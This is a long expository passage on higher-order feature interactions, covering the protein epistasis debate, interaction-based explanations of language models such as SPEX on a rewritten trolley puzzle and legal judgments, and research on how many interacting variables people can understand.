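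Some earlier studies reported extensive high-order epistasis, while others attributed less than 10 per cent of the variation to it. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 datasets, each with 32 to 160,000 possible versions. They argued that many earlier studies had overestimated epistasis by using a single reference and failing to allow for a nonlinear scale.

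Their example of the first problem has the same four outputs as an alarm that needs both fever and low blood pressure:

| Reference patient | Effect of changing fever | Effect of changing blood pressure | Interaction | Variance explained by single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0% |
| Fever only | 0 | +1 | −1 | 33% |
| Both symptoms | −1 | −1 | +1 | 67% |

Park and colleagues write that the interaction changes in both size and sign, although here only the sign changes. The share explained by single effects depends entirely on the reference, though biologists might take it as a measure of the protein's simplicity.

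Reference-free analysis measures every effect from the average of all versions instead of from the wild type. It is functional ANOVA with every version weighted equally.

To deal with the nonlinear scale, Park and colleagues added up the effects to get a score s, then converted s into a measurement with the S-shaped curve L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−s)), where L and U are the lowest and highest measurable values. As with the classifier that added up log-odds, effects that add up in s can appear to interact in the measurements.

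They then tested how well each fit predicted versions left out of it:

| Highest order in the fit | Median variance explained without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 92% |
| 2 | 87% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% |

With the curve, single effects and pairs explained at least 92 per cent of the variance in every dataset. At most 2 per cent of the versions in any dataset differed from the prediction by over a fifth of the measured range. Park and colleagues also computed effects by subtraction from the wild type and used them to predict versions with more mutations. These predictions explained a median of less than 20 per cent of the variance, even with third-order effects and the curve.

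### The reply: identical predictions

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, responded to a preprint of the article. They had produced several of the datasets and objected that most of the original studies had not used subtraction. Those studies had kept the wild type as the reference but estimated all the effects together by least squares, which minimises the total squared error across all measurements.

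Dupic and colleagues show that this method makes the same predictions as reference-free analysis when both stop at the same order. The two-symptom alarm illustrates why. The best fit without an interaction predicts −1/4 for neither symptom, 1/4 for one and 3/4 for both. If we code absent and present as 0 and 1, we write this fit as a constant of −1/4 plus 1/2 for each symptom present. If we code them as −1 and +1, we get the same predictions from a constant of 1/4, adding 1/4 for each symptom present and subtracting 1/4 for each one absent.

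Including the interaction makes both descriptions exact. The 0/1 coding gives a single term of 1, and the −1/+1 coding gives four terms of 1/4. Dupic and colleagues use these four outputs to argue that the two sides differ only in how they interpret the parameters. The team confirmed that the predictions matched in simulations and in their own data on an antibody with 16 variable sites. Their proof covers sites with two possible amino acids, as in 12 of the 20 datasets.

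They also object to the name "reference-free", because the averages depend on which mutations the experiment includes. Adding a site or fixing a mutation can change all the effects, just as moving our alarm to a ward with fewer symptoms changed its components. They recommend choosing the description to suit the question. Reference-based effects suit an antibody evolving from a known ancestor one mutation at a time, while averages suit populations in which sexual reproduction keeps shuffling the mutations.

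Dupic and colleagues deny that explained variance measures importance. In their antibody data, a test on held-out variants favoured a model with fifth-order terms, although those terms explained little additional variance. Some fifth-order effects reached 0.5, against an estimated error of about 0.005.

### The rejoinder: different meanings

The article appeared in *Nature Communications* with its conclusions unchanged. In a separate preprint, *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) accept that the predictions are the same and that the methods would be equivalent if prediction were the only goal. But they want to learn from the terms what causes a protein to work, and they argue that least squares does not recover the reference-based terms. In the fit above, the constant should be the output for a patient with neither symptom, which is 0, but least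 squares gives −1/4.

They are right about the individual terms. Dupic and colleagues themselves say their interpretation holds only if the fit already includes most of the relevant interactions. Both the −1/4 and fever's negative k-SII score arise because the low-order terms compensate for an interaction that the description leaves out.

Park and colleagues are less convincing when they call it contradictory for high-order interactions to be widespread and significant but explain almost no variance. Suppose ten mutations each add 1 to a measurement, and the version with all ten gains an extra 1. If there is no measurement error, the extra 1 is a real tenth-order dividend. But it affects only one of the 1,024 possible versions, so the mutations' individual effects explain more than 99.9 per cent of the variance.

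Noise could still have produced the fifth-order effects in the antibody data. Park and colleagues simulated a protein with no fifth-order effects, yet the estimated fifth-order effects were larger than all the others. However, their simulation used 243 measurements to estimate 243 terms, so errors could not average out. The fifth-order antibody model has 6,885 terms for up to 65,536 measurements, so the simulation doesn't settle whether the antibody effects are real.

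The groups also disagree about the S-shaped curve. For one antibody tested against influenza B, 99.9 per cent of the versions were at the lower limit of measurement, and using the curve raised the variance explained by single effects from 1 to 97 per cent. Park and colleagues conclude that mutations add up on a hidden scale and that binding becomes measurable only above a certain total, like the alarm in the previous section that adds up evidence until it passes a threshold. Dupic and colleagues think that several mutations may have no effect separately and allow binding only in combination, like the alarm that needs all four symptoms. According to the preprint by Park and colleagues, only 81 versions were above the limit, which leaves little evidence for choosing between the explanations.

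Each group supports its position with simulations. Dupic and colleagues found that four real pairwise interactions bent the results of an additive model into a curve that a researcher could mistake for a measurement limit. Park and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve did not hide interactions among three sites. Both results are possible, so researchers have to decide for each dataset whether the curve is appropriate. Dupic and colleagues recommend measuring the nonlinearity directly where possible.

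*The genetic architecture of protein stability* (Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues, 2024) also supports the finding that low-order effects explain most of the variance, and calls the architecture of at least some proteins "remarkably simple". But there can still be many low-order effects. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* (Metzger, Park and colleagues, 2024), which shares its main authors with the reanalysis, reports that third-order effects account for only 2 per cent of the variance in a DNA-binding protein, yet it takes more than 7,000 terms to account for 99 per cent. In the 20 datasets, 6 to 44 terms explained 90 per cent of the variance in all but one protein, whose sites the experimenters had chosen because they interact.

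### What stays the same

Changing the basis doesn't affect the value function or any prediction made from a complete list of terms. Changing the baseline produces a new value function, but the model still returns the same output for every complete input. If a model is a sum of parts that each use at most three features, no fixed baseline or marginal masking can produce a fourth-order interaction. Conditional masking can, because its value function also depends on how the features are related in the data.

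A sentence about a single score must therefore name the baseline and, if the method averages over several values, say where they come from. It must also say whether the score belongs to an AND, an OR or a parity pattern. If the method stops at some order, the sentence must also give that order and say whether the score is an exact difference between outputs or part of a fit. "These four sites interact strongly" includes none of this. "Relative to the wild type, the four mutations together raise binding by 0.5 more than their smaller combinations predict" gives the baseline and the pattern, and a biologist could check it by measuring 16 versions of the protein.

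Statements about the outputs themselves need less explanation. "The alarm sounds for patients with all four symptoms and for nobody else" is true whichever baseline or basis we use, because it describes the function without dividing it into terms.

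## Whether interactions match anything people already recognise

A doctor would probably recognise the alarm's four symptoms as signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. "The alarm detects sepsis" is much easier to remember than a fourth-order dividend, but it is also a broader claim. Some patients with sepsis have an unusually low temperature instead of a fever, and the alarm would not go off for them.

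Researchers have linked interactions to things people can already name, such as a double negative, part of an object, or the facts that answer a question. Some compared interaction scores with labels that people had produced beforehand. Others computed the scores first and then looked for a familiar idea that fit them, which is weaker evidence because people can find a reason why almost any group of words belongs together.

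### Phrases and parts of images

In 2020, Tsang and colleagues compared several scores with human labels. Their system, Archipelago, combines the joint-effect score ArchAttribute with a method for finding groups of interacting features. The method computes the four-term difference for every pair of features twice, once with all other features in place and once with all of them masked, and averages the squares of the two results. If two of the strongest pairs share a feature, Archipelago merges them. It can therefore build a group of five words from a chain of pairs without testing for a fifth-order interaction.

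For text, the team used film reviews in which people had rated phrases for sentiment on a five-point scale, and correlated each score with the ratings. For images, they used photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects, and checked whether the segments showing the object the network had named scored higher than the others. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Correlation with phrase ratings | Agreement with image labels |
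|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute (joint effect, other features masked) | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Joint effect with other features in place | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 | 0.530 |

These figures cover only the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores, but Tsang and colleagues report similar results for the rest.

The labels favour the joint effect because the raters judged whole phrases, not interactions. Anyone would rate "bad, awful" as negative, in line with its joint effect, although its interaction is positive. The low correlations therefore show that an interaction score is a poor measure of a phrase's sentiment, not that it is a poor measure of interaction. The two Shapley indices took too long to compute for large groups, so the team ran them only on pairs. The comparison does not show whether third- or fourth-order interactions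 match human categories.

Where there were no labels, the researchers interpreted the results themselves. In an advertising model trained on click data, they found a positive score for the combination of a user's device and a banner's position. This score shows only that this device and this position together raise the model's output. The researchers take it to mean that the model chooses the position to suit the device, but the model receives the position as an input.

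### "Never fails" and the dog with the ball

Kang and colleagues introduce SPEX with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, although neither word expresses praise.

| Words restored | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | +1 |
| "never" | −2 |
| "fails" | −2 |
| both | +2 |

Each word lowers the output by 3 on its own. The interaction is 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = +7, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each word, so each scores −3 + 3.5 = +0.5. A reader who saw only these scores might think the model treats "fails" as mild praise. The interaction corrects that impression and fits what a reader knows about double negatives, since removing either half reverses the meaning.

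Calling the pair a double negative also implies how the model should rate other sentences. If the model treats "never fails to" as "always", it should rate "Her acting never fails to bore" as negative. If it has only learned that "never fails" tends to appear in favourable reviews, it may rate that sentence as positive. Both models could have the same interaction in the original sentence, so we would need the second to tell them apart.

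Kang and colleagues divided a photograph into 48 patches and asked the model LLaVA-NeXT what the photograph showed. It answered, "A dog playing with a basketball". The patches with the dog and those with the ball interacted positively in the log probability of that answer. The researchers suggest that the model understands that the dog is playing with the ball. But a model that writes "playing" whenever it detects a dog and a ball could produce the same interaction. A photograph of a dog asleep beside a ball would be a better test.

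### Sentences that answer a question together

The best evidence of a match comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For example, to say where a film's director was born, a reader may need one sentence that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. The people who built the dataset marked the sentences needed for each answer before anyone computed an interaction.

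Kang and colleagues masked whole sentences and measured how likely the language model Llama 3.2 3B was to repeat its original answer. They took the ten strongest interactions for each question and calculated what share of the sentences in each interaction people had marked. The average share was higher for SPEX than for third-order versions of Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf (a variant that weights all masked inputs equally), however many masked inputs the methods used.

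This lead may not come entirely from reproducing the model better. For inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, SPEX explained 87 per cent of the variance in the masked outputs, compared with 77 per cent for Faith-Banzhaf. But for inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, SPEX explained 67 per cent and Faith-Banzhaf 72 per cent.

The measure shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but not necessarily that it finds interactions between them. A single marked sentence counts as a perfect match, so a list could score well without containing any group of sentences. The measure also ignores the sign of an interaction. Two marked sentences that repeat the same fact would count as much as two that each supply half of the answer, although the two pairs' interactions have opposite signs.

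In one example, a text of 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked. There are 341,376 ways to choose three sentences from 128, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But this is a single example that the researchers chose to display, and SPEX explained on average only 63 per cent of the variance for texts of 64 to 127 sentences.

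Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX, which trains a collection of small decision trees on the model's outputs for masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. It produces explanations as accurate as SPEX's with about a tenth as many runs of the model. The team also used HotpotQA, but they measured how well ProxySPEX reproduces the model's outputs, not how well the interactions match the marked sentences.

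Butler and colleagues also applied the method to an image classifier's training data, treating each training image as a feature to find which ones affected the classification of a test image. Some pairs with a redundant effect were visibly almost identical. Other groups combined images of different classes that were more useful together than separately. The researchers explain that such images jointly shape the boundary between classes, but a person can't see that boundary in the pictures.

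### The trolley puzzle

In the trolley problem, a well-known puzzle in ethics, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track with one person. Kang and colleagues rewrote the puzzle so that the trolley is heading away from the five. Nobody is in danger, and pulling the lever might strain the bystander, who hasn't stretched. They asked GPT-4o mini whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The sensible answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time.

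To find out why, Kang and colleagues masked words in the story and measured the log probability of "true" minus that of "false". SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction between both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". They consider this combination typical of the original puzzle and suggest that the model "may be over-fit", meaning it has learned the familiar version so thoroughly that it misses the change.

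The score shows that the four words together push the model towards "false" by more than their smaller combinations account for. It depends on how the researchers masked the words. They replaced each one with a marker for an unknown word, so the model received damaged text. They left the final statement unmasked, so "pull the lever" was always visible. The interaction therefore involves the extra mentions in the story rather than the presence or absence of a lever.

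To conclude from this that the model is over-fitting, a reader has to assume that it learned the original puzzle in training, that these words trigger what it learned, and that it then gives the usual answer instead of working out a new one. All of this is plausible, but the score doesn't establish it. The model might instead tend to answer "false" in general, or it might misinterpret "away from" or "should not" in any story. Rewriting the prompt could distinguish these explanations.

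| Change to the prompt | Correct answer | Answer expected from over-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| The trolley heads towards the five people | false | false, about as often as before |
| The statement becomes "You should pull the lever" | false | true |
| A boulder and a gate replace the trolley and the lever | true | true, much more often than before |

A model that prefers "false" would also answer "false" to the new statement, whereas an over-fitted model would switch to "true". A model that has trouble with "away from" would still get the boulder example wrong.

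None of these changes tests the fourth-order interaction. To test it, the researchers could replace the four words with synonyms in every possible combination, which takes 16 versions of the story. If the model identifies the puzzle only when all four words are present, replacing any one of them should raise the log probability of "true" about as much as replacing all four. If each word adds its own evidence, the log probability should rise with each replacement.

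Kang and colleagues did rewrite the prompt for another model, Llama 3.2 3B, which had answered the original prompt correctly in only 11.8 per cent of 1,000 attempts. Different words seemed to mislead this model. Many words in the last sentence, about the strain and the stretching, had negative scores of their own. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent, even though the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. This is good evidence that the sentence misleads the model, but it supports the single-word scores more than any interaction. The model still answered wrongly in almost four out of five attempts, so most of the error has another cause.

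SPEX also found a strong negative interaction in Llama between "trolley" and the first word of the story, "A". These words could be cues for the puzzle's usual opening, or the interaction could be an accident of masking. Both explanations are easy to produce after seeing the result, so it gives little support to either.

### A convincing explanation can be wrong

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately describes what the model does. Agreement with human expectations is evidence of plausibility. Suppose an image network recognises boats by the water around them. In the image test that Tsang and colleagues used, people had labelled the boat, so a faithful explanation that highlighted the water would do badly, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the boat would do well.

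A match can still be evidence about the model if it would be unlikely by chance. The six words of "Her acting never fails to impress" form only 15 pairs, and a reader could make sense of several of them, such as "acting" with "impress", so finding one meaningful pair is unsurprising. Finding the three marked sentences out of 128 is much stronger evidence, because people had chosen them in advance and the method could have returned any of hundreds of thousands of other triples.

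Focusing on matches also leaves most interactions unexplained. For HotpotQA texts of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX described the model's behaviour with an average of 73 terms. People had marked at most three sentences per question, which can form only seven groups, so about nine in ten of those terms must include a sentence that nobody marked. Some of these may be weak or due to noise, but an explanation that mentions only recognisable terms makes the model look simpler than it is.

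Defenders of the comparison can reply that a mismatch may be more useful than a match. If a faithful explanation contains something no expert would accept, the model may be at fault. A study of legal judgments takes this approach.

### Facts that should not affect a verdict

In *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), Quanshi Zhang's group tested four language models, including SaulLM and BAI-Law, which were trained on legal texts. For each case, two senior lawyers chose ten phrases, and 16 legal experts and volunteers voted on whether each was relevant to the charge, irrelevant or forbidden. A forbidden phrase is one that should not affect the verdict, such as a description of what someone else did.

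The researchers then computed AND and OR interactions between the phrases. An AND interaction counted as reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR interaction counted as reliable in proportion to how many of its phrases were relevant. Across five datasets, with 100 cases for each task, the researchers judged more than half of the interactions unreasonable, even when the verdict was correct.

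In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, slightly injuring him, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM correctly gave "assault" as the charge against Andy. "Slightly injured" and "bit" raised the score for that answer by 0.47 and 0.33. "With a shovel" also raised it, by 0.93, and "death" lowered it by 1.04, although both describe what Bob did. Only 41.5 per cent of the total interaction strength was reliable for SaulLM, and 44.5 per cent for BAI-Law.

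These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. The Andy and Bob case has four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases. Another case, in which Andy puts Bob into a coma with a punch, has four relevant phrases, six irrelevant and none forbidden. The table shows what share of all possible AND groups would count as reliable in each case.

| Phrases in the group | Andy and Bob | The punch |
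|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 7% | 93% |

When the text contains forbidden phrases, larger groups are less likely than smaller ones to count as reliable, and when it doesn't, they are more likely to. For OR interactions, the expected share is 40 per cent at every size. In the punch case, both models scored about 77 per cent. Some of the gap between the two cases therefore comes from the scoring rule rather than from the models handling the punch better. The low figures for Andy and Bob are still concerning because they are close to what we would expect from models that ignore who did what.

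The study also provides less evidence about higher-order interactions than readers would expect from its title. The models relied mainly on small groups of features, and "death" and "with a shovel" are single phrases, which count as interactions only because the researchers use the word broadly.

The strongest support for the reply is a case in which two men rob Andy, a judge, on his way home. The phrase "a judge" raised SaulLM's score for "robbery" by 0.19, although the victim's job has no bearing on whether a robbery took place. Replacing "a judge" with "a volunteer" changed the model's answer from "robbery" to "not mentioned". The answer stayed "robbery" with "a lawyer" or "a policeman", but also changed with "a programmer". The suspicious score reflected a real fault, which anyone can check by editing the sentence. We would need many more cases to call it a bias in favour of legal professions,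 because a single borderline answer may change for trivial reasons.

The scoring rule missed part of this fault. A third-order interaction between the victim's job, "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the victim's job was changed from judge to volunteer. The rule had counted this interaction as reliable because "belongings" is relevant to robbery and none of the three phrases is forbidden. Labelling a group reliable may therefore hide a feature that a reader should question. Changing the job was a better test than the label, and it did not require anyone to decide in advance what the interaction meant.

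Kang and colleagues write that manually inspecting the interactions SPEX finds can be slow, that useful ways to display them differ between text and images, and that users must avoid over-interpreting the results. Butler and colleagues add that interactions contain more information than scores for single features but are harder to take in.

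## How many interacting features a reader can understand

A statement about an interaction can be too complicated for anyone to follow, even if it is true of the model and specifies its baseline, output scale and context. Psychologists have tested how many variables people can relate to one another at once, and developers of explanation tools have watched people use displays of interactions.

### Cakes and bar graphs

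Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) ran the most direct test, reported in *How many variables can humans process?* They gave bar graphs of invented data to 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience interpreting such data. Each graph covered an everyday topic, such as which cakes people prefer, and came with an incomplete description. Participants had to choose the words that made the description true.

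With two variables, the description might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. With a third, the reader also has to decide whether this difference between carrot and chocolate cakes is larger when the cakes are iced than when they are plain. With a fourth, the reader has to decide whether icing affects the difference more in rich cakes than in low-fat ones. Because each variable has two values, these are the same nested differences as in a Harsanyi dividend.

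Each extra variable doubles the number of bars, which could by itself make a graph harder to read. The researchers therefore compared each three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had eight bars in total, and each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems, keeping the amount of text about the same. Accuracy and speed still fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Their confidence fell too, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a press release about the experiment. A typical comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

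Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, later gave a version of the task to 86 students, most of whom knew little about interactions. The students received a worked example and a practice problem for each type, then answered two problems of each type without feedback.

| Problem | Bars | Students with both answers right | Share of all answers right | Average time |
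|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 75 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 65 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 63 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 50 | 72% | 65 seconds |

Each problem had four possible answers, so guessing would have got about 25 per cent right. Four-way interactions were harder, but with some training most students could read them. Du and Sun write that students were 2.13 times more likely to answer the paired three-way problems correctly than the four-way ones, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the percentages differ much less. The students had no five-way problems, so the study can't confirm that performance drops to chance for five-way interactions.

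### Relational complexity

Halford, Wilson and Phillips had already proposed an explanation in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998). They argue that people are limited by how many variables they must relate at once, which they call relational complexity, rather than by the amount of information. They put the limit at about four variables and call it soft because estimates vary.

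One example from Halford, Wilson and Phillips is the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." The words are easy, but a reader has to keep three people and three verbs in mind before working out who did what. "The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept" contains the same facts and is easy to follow, because we can take in one relation at a time. They call this division into steps segmentation.

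Segmentation works only if it loses no information. Suppose John played tennis at the school, and John and Mark both played soccer at the park. We can record this in two lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game was played. If Mark also played soccer at the school, the lists would wrongly imply that John might have too, so we have to consider person, game and place together. Similarly, the pairs of words in "not very good" accounted for the whole output, but they would not have if there had been a third-order interaction.

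For a reader of interaction scores, the limit of four may mean three or four features, depending on how the explanation is worded. In the 1998 article, the outcome counts as a variable, so a three-way interaction involves four variables. The 2005 experiment found a limit of four variables without counting the outcome separately. The wording of the test may explain the difference, because it encouraged participants to treat the gap between fresh and frozen cakes as a single preference, which merges the outcome with one of the variables.

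Halford, Wilson and Phillips report a similar result from a survey of academics and graduate students who were used to interpreting interactions. Ten said the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence was two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. They were told to ignore the effects of scale, so they might have been less confident with real data.

*Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) suggests that reasoning and working memory have related limits. But *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure these limits, so designers of explanations should treat a limit of four interacting features as a rough guide.

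### Simple rules with high-order interactions

Relational complexity applies to the hardest single step in a task. A nurse can check the alarm's four symptoms one at a time and stop as soon as one is missing, so no step involves more than one symptom. The same procedure would work for an alarm that required twenty symptoms, although its only interaction would be of order twenty. Even the parity model, which outputs 1 when an odd number of features are present, is easy to follow if we go through the features and switch between "odd" and "even" each time a feature is present.

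The order of an interaction is therefore a poor measure of how hard a model is to understand. It is a better guide to how hard the definition of the score is to understand, because each extra feature adds another round of subtraction. A reader can calculate a fourth-order dividend by subtracting the 16 outputs in pairs to get eight differences, then four, two and one, but can't tell from the final number which outputs it came from.

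A reader also needs to know which steps to take. Halford, Wilson and Phillips point out that people must understand a task's structure before they can plan how to divide it, unless someone teaches them. The nurse's procedure comes from the alarm's rule, and nobody could derive it from the fourth-order dividend of 1 alone.

### Adding one feature at a time

FINCH, a visual tool by Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), is meant to make interactions easier to follow by introducing features one at a time. In their example of hourly bicycle rentals, the user starts with a curve of the average prediction for each hour, which peaks at rush hour. If the case to be explained is from a winter weekend, adding the day of the week produces a new curve based only on weekend records, with a single peak in the afternoon. Adding the season then narrows the records to winter weekends. The display keeps the original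 curve in grey and shows only the latest two of the others, so the user can see what the last feature changed.

Suppose we use FINCH on a large group of patients, and each of the alarm's symptoms occurs in half of them, independently of the other symptoms. We put fever on the horizontal axis and add the other three symptoms one by one.

| Symptoms added | Alarm rate without fever | Alarm rate with fever |
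|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/8 |
| low blood pressure | 0 | 1/4 |
| low blood pressure, fast pulse | 0 | 1/2 |
| low blood pressure, fast pulse, confusion | 0 | 1 |

This is a good explanation of the alarm. Each row differs from the one above by one symptom, and the last row shows that fever determines whether the alarm goes off for a patient who has the other three symptoms.

FINCH has an optional view that separates the new feature's own effect from its interactions, but this view is much harder to read. The alarm sounds for 1/16 of all patients and 1/8 of confused patients, so confusion's own effect is 1/16. FINCH moves the previous curve up by that amount, to 1/16 without fever and 9/16 with it, and highlights the distance from there to the new curve. This distance is the interaction effect, which is −1/16 without fever and +7/16 with it.

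The 7/16 is the sum of seven interactions between confusion and the other symptoms, three with one other symptom, three with two, and one with all three. Each is worth 1/16 under functional ANOVA, so the fourth-order interaction makes up only a seventh of the total. A user could easily mistake the total for the fourth-order interaction, since the display now involves four symptoms. When Kleinau and colleagues say FINCH shows higher-order interactions, they mean that it can combine many features in one display, without isolating the highest-order interaction.

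FINCH averages over real records that resemble the case, without changing any feature's value, so it avoids impossible combinations such as July in winter. But like conditional masking, it can show an interaction with a feature that the model ignores.

FINCH can also run out of similar records. It always includes at least 50 records and at least the most similar 5 per cent of the data. If half of the patients have each symptom, only about 3 per cent have any particular five symptoms, so FINCH has to add patients who lack at least one of them. It shows how closely the records match the case, but the user has to notice when the match is poor.

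### What the studies of explanation tools measured

Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH on five people with extensive experience in machine learning. After a guided introduction, the participants thought aloud while using the tool to answer questions about a model of diabetes risk. They quickly understood how adding one feature narrowed the records, but some needed help with more features. All five struggled with the interaction view, though three eventually felt they understood it. Kleinau and colleagues conclude that the view may need a major redesign or a longer tutorial.

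Five people are too few to show how common the difficulty is. If half of all such experts found the view hard, all five people in a random sample would struggle with it about one time in 32. Still, if specialists had trouble with the view after a personal introduction, developers shouldn't assume that doctors or loan officers will understand it.

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) selected twelve forms of explanation that they judged to require no technical knowledge, including one for feature interactions. They gave 32 laypeople cards with mock explanations for tasks in health, safety, finance and education. Participants selected and sorted the cards and discussed what they liked and disliked. The results help designers learn what people want from an explanation, but choosing a card is not evidence that someone could use it to predict what the model will do.

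These studies measured different kinds of understanding. Someone may read a graph correctly, predict the model's output for a new case, or simply feel that the model makes sense.

| Source | Participants | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| *How many variables can humans process?* | 30 experienced academics and graduate students | Reading a graph, and confidence |
| Survey in Halford, Wilson and Phillips | 30 experienced academics and graduate students | Confidence only |
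| Du and Sun | 86 students | Reading a graph |
| Kleinau and colleagues | 5 machine-learning experts | Observed difficulties, and ratings of the tool |
| Jin and colleagues | 32 laypeople | Preferences and opinions |

None of these studies reports how accurately people predicted a model's output from an explanation of a higher-order interaction. The prediction tests described earlier for written explanations and groups of features used programs or language models instead of people. *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, another study of graph reading, had 42 expert participants, but its graphs showed only two variables and an outcome.

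The FINCH participants gave the tool a high usability score, 82 out of 100, and agreed that its explanations helped them understand the model. But they may have overestimated their understanding. *The Flatland Fallacy* (Jolly and Chang, 2018) reviews research in which people overestimated how well they understood a device, such as a quartz watch, until someone asked them to explain it. The overestimate was larger for devices whose workings were hard to observe, as those of a black-box model are.

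In the bar-graph experiment, by contrast, confidence fell along with accuracy. Participants could see all the bars and could tell that they had lost track. A reader who gets only a single score, or a fluent sentence about it, has no similar sign that they have failed to follow the interaction.

### Giving the group a name

A defender of higher-order explanations can reply that people often deal with complicated things by naming them. Halford, Wilson and Phillips call this conceptual chunking. Speed, for example, is a relation between distance and time, but a driver can read it as one position on a dial. Once we have a concept of speed, we can use it to define acceleration, and then use acceleration to define force, without relating more than four things at once. Similarly, a doctor could replace the alarm's four symptoms with "sepsis signs" and remember only that the alarm sounds when they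 are present.

Chunking temporarily hides the relations inside the chunk from the reader. *Planning Following Stroke* notes that a dial showing speed is adequate if only the current speed matters, but doesn't show how speed would change with distance or time. Likewise, a nurse who knows only that "the alarm responds to sepsis signs" can't tell whether the alarm will stop if the fever goes away.

The name fits many different alarms. Suppose a reader knows that the alarm sounds for a patient with all four signs and stays silent for a patient with none. It could sound or stay silent for each of the other 14 combinations, so 2¹⁴, or 16,384, different alarms fit what the reader knows. Even if we assume that an extra sign never silences an alarm, 166 remain, including one that sounds when any two signs are present and one that responds only to confusion.

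"All four signs present" is a better name because it specifies the rule. It still reduces four features to one yes-or-no condition, without losing any information about the alarm's output, which depends only on that condition. Many interactions have no such name. If a model's output is different for every combination of four features, any single yes-or-no condition will group together combinations with different outputs.

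People also have to learn a chunk, which according to Halford, Wilson and Phillips takes experience in which the same elements consistently belong together. Doctors have that experience with sepsis, but nobody has it with "trolley", "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", the group that SPEX found in the rewritten puzzle. Readers who call this group "the trolley problem" are applying a concept they learned elsewhere. The name makes the score easy to remember, but somebody still has to check whether the model uses the words as the name implies.

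### Showing contrasting cases

We could also leave out the score and show the reader a few cases that differ in one feature. Jin and colleagues include such counterfactual examples among their twelve forms, and cite earlier findings that people prefer explanations that contrast one outcome with another. For the alarm, we could show that it sounds for a patient with all four symptoms and stays silent for four other patients, each lacking a different symptom.

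These five cases are easy to understand because each comparison involves only one change. If adding a symptom can never silence the alarm, the five cases also determine its output for all 16 combinations of symptoms. The alarm is silent for every group of three symptoms, so it must be silent for every smaller group too. The reader can work this out without thinking about a fourth-order difference.

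Without that assumption, the reader doesn't know the other 11 outputs. The assumption is reasonable for a hospital alarm, but it often fails for language models. For example, "good" raised a sentiment score on its own but lowered it after "not". Whoever chooses the cases therefore has to check combinations that the reader never sees and state what the selection assumes.

### Exploring the model

Readers could instead choose the cases themselves. All five participants in the FINCH study frequently changed feature values to see how the prediction changed, and Kleinau and colleagues take this as a sign that interactive explanations have great potential. By exploring, readers can work through the problem in small steps, and they may discover that a name or a selection of cases was misleading.

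What users discover depends on which patient they start with. If they start with a patient who has all four symptoms, removing any one stops the alarm, so they will soon see that each symptom matters. If they start with a patient who has only fever and low blood pressure, no single change sets off the alarm. A user who tries all four changes could conclude that none of the symptoms matters, even though adding both missing symptoms would have set off the alarm. With ten features there are 1,024 combinations, and a user who changes one feature at a time from a single starting point sees only 11 of them.

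Users may also stop when they feel they understand, which Jolly and Chang's examples suggest could be too early. A developer can check their understanding by asking them to predict whether the alarm will sound for new patients. The test should include patients with two or three symptoms, because someone who believes each symptom adds a little to the risk would still be right about patients with all four symptoms or none.
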